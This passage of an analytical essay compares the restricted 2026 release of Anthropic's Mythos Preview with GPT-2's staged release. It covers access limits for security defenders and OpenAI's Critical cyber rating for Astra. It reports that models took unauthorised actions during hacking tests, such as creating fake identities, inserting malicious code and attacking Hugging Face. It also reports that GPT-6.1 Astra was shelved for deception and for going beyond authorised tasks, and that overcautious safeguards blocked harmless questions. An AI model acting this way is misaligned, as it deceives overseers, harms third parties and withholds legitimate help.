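Another commenter asked what a company could publish that people would accept as genuine. Hashes and outside tests are a partial answer, because a company that only wanted attention would find them hard to fake.

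Anthropic had a commercial reason to make Mythos sound impressive. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported in June that, within about two weeks, both companies had issued warnings, released their strongest models and filed confidentially to go public. Investors may be attracted to a product described as powerful enough to be dangerous. This motive is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it doesn't change the test results.

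### How far GPT-2 and Mythos are alike

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the announcement | Sample texts, but no experiment on misuse | Working exploits, repaired flaws and hashes |
| Main harm feared | Deception | Break-ins and sabotage |
| Who matched it | Graduate students, after six months | Probably OpenAI, after five months |
| Length of delay | Nine months, until the full weights were public | Nine weeks, until a newer model with safeguards was public |

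The most important difference between GPT-2 and Mythos is the kind of harm involved. It is easier to test whether an exploit works than to measure how much damage a false article does. Developers can also fix a software flaw permanently, which protects everyone who installs the update, but nobody could fix the public's tendency to believe fake articles during the GPT-2 delay. Waiting can therefore prevent a larger share of the harm from Mythos, provided that people use the time to fix flaws and install updates.

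Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, and developers probably could not have fixed them all in the nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. At a hypothetical rate of 100 a week, they would have fixed 900. The safeguards on Fable 5 had to keep people from using it to exploit the rest.

Mythos was much harder to copy than GPT-2, but this gained Anthropic little time because its main rival was already building a similar model. The difficulty did limit who could catch up. A large company can keep its model on its own servers and block dangerous requests, whereas the students who copied GPT-2 published their weights. Government tests of Kimi K3 showed that open-weight developers were further behind.

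GPT-2's delay ended when anyone could download the full model and do anything with it. By that standard, the delay for Mythos had not ended by October, because Anthropic still vetted the people who could use the version with fewer blocks. In one respect, caution was easier to justify in 2019, because OpenAI could never take back the weights once it released them.

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* made a different comparison, arguing that fears about open models had surged after GPT-2 and again after GPT-4, and that both waves "came and went". It accepted that the abilities Anthropic described were very strong, and objected mainly to people using them to argue for restricting open weights. Two earlier false alarms are a reason to ask for good evidence the third time, but they reveal little about the danger of a model that, unlike GPT-2, can take over computers.

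The April article that recalled Amodei's warning about GPT-2 also noted that far more powerful models had since appeared without catastrophe, but it acknowledged that he might be right this time.

### Defenders left without the model

Restricting Mythos kept it from many computer security professionals. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* accepted that keeping out malicious users might be part of the solution, but called the restrictions excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, worried about startups, companies outside the AI industry and independent researchers, who might otherwise invent new defences.

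Fable 5 did not solve this problem. Two writers for the SANS Institute, neither of whom had used Mythos, tried Fable on security work and "rapidly hit a wall". Small questions about security, and some unrelated to it, made the system switch to a weaker Opus model. Their experience suggests that the guardrails Marcus dismissed were strict, though a filter can stop harmless questions and still miss a clever attacker.

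For widely used software, most defenders can benefit without access to the model. When the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, a hospital only has to install the update. Finding flaws was also not the main bottleneck in April. Anthropic was already sending reports through human reviewers to avoid flooding the maintainers, so thousands of extra users might have found flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

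The objection is stronger for software that a company has written for its own use, because none of Anthropic's partners will examine it. It is also strong for people who build security tools and need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. Anthropic's October programme, which has three tiers of access, addresses part of the objection. The programme expanded a scheme that Anthropic had announced in April, so it was not an admission that the original restrictions were wrong.

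### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI first responded to Mythos a week after Anthropic's announcement, by limiting its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security companies and researchers, as Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) reported. The model was a version of OpenAI's flagship with fewer guardrails, which made it better at finding flaws. OpenAI planned to extend its programme for verified users to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, far more than Anthropic had allowed to use Mythos. By June, both companies offered the public a model with guardrails and gave selected users a less restricted one.

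In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

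Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Sam Altman also said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not always behave as their developers intended. Anthropic replied that its commitment to safety had not changed and that its guardrails prevented such behaviour.

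On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra was the first of OpenAI's own models to receive that rating from the company, though Axios described this as the first time any model had posed such a risk. Mythos Preview had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, so it might well have met the threshold in April.

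OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A Critical rating requires better safeguards but doesn't require a developer to keep the model secret permanently. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only selected users would get some abilities at first. The safeguards might also block legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security, which is much the same problem that Fable 5 users had found.

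OpenAI was more cautious about the next version. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Developers had mainly feared that people would misuse GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, but with GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI worried about what the model itself would do. Anthropic had also considered that danger in April. It had reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had taken that precaution. It called the finished model its best-aligned yet, but warned that its rare bad actions could be very concerning.

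Events over the summer made the warning look justified. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5. The models had tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. An anonymous source told Axios that researchers had real concerns, and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had begun a broader change in how the labs thought about safety.

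These incidents strengthen the case for restricting later models but give only limited support to the April decision, which Anthropic based mainly on the risk of misuse.

### Judging Mythos by results and by earlier commitments

Marcus concluded that the April warning had been a performance because Anthropic later released a related model. Interconnects also reasoned from results, citing the harmless aftermath of GPT-2 and GPT-4. Neither argument shows that Anthropic misread the evidence it had in April.

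Statements made before the results came in can be checked with less hindsight. OpenAI defined its Critical threshold before it tested Astra, so it could not choose a definition to suit the scores. In August, however, it was already rewriting the framework, saying that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. If the new version sets a different threshold, Astra will be harder to compare with later models.

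Graham made the clearest forecast about Mythos itself. On 7 April he said that other companies would release models with similar capabilities in 6 to 18 months, which meant October 2026 at the earliest. If GPT-6 Astra counts as similar, as OpenAI's description suggests, the first one arrived on 3 September, after 149 days and about a month before Graham's range began. Clark had found the opposite error in OpenAI's 2019 predictions, because the misuses came much later than expected. The two errors are not directly comparable, since Graham was predicting what models would be able to do rather than how much damage people would do with them.
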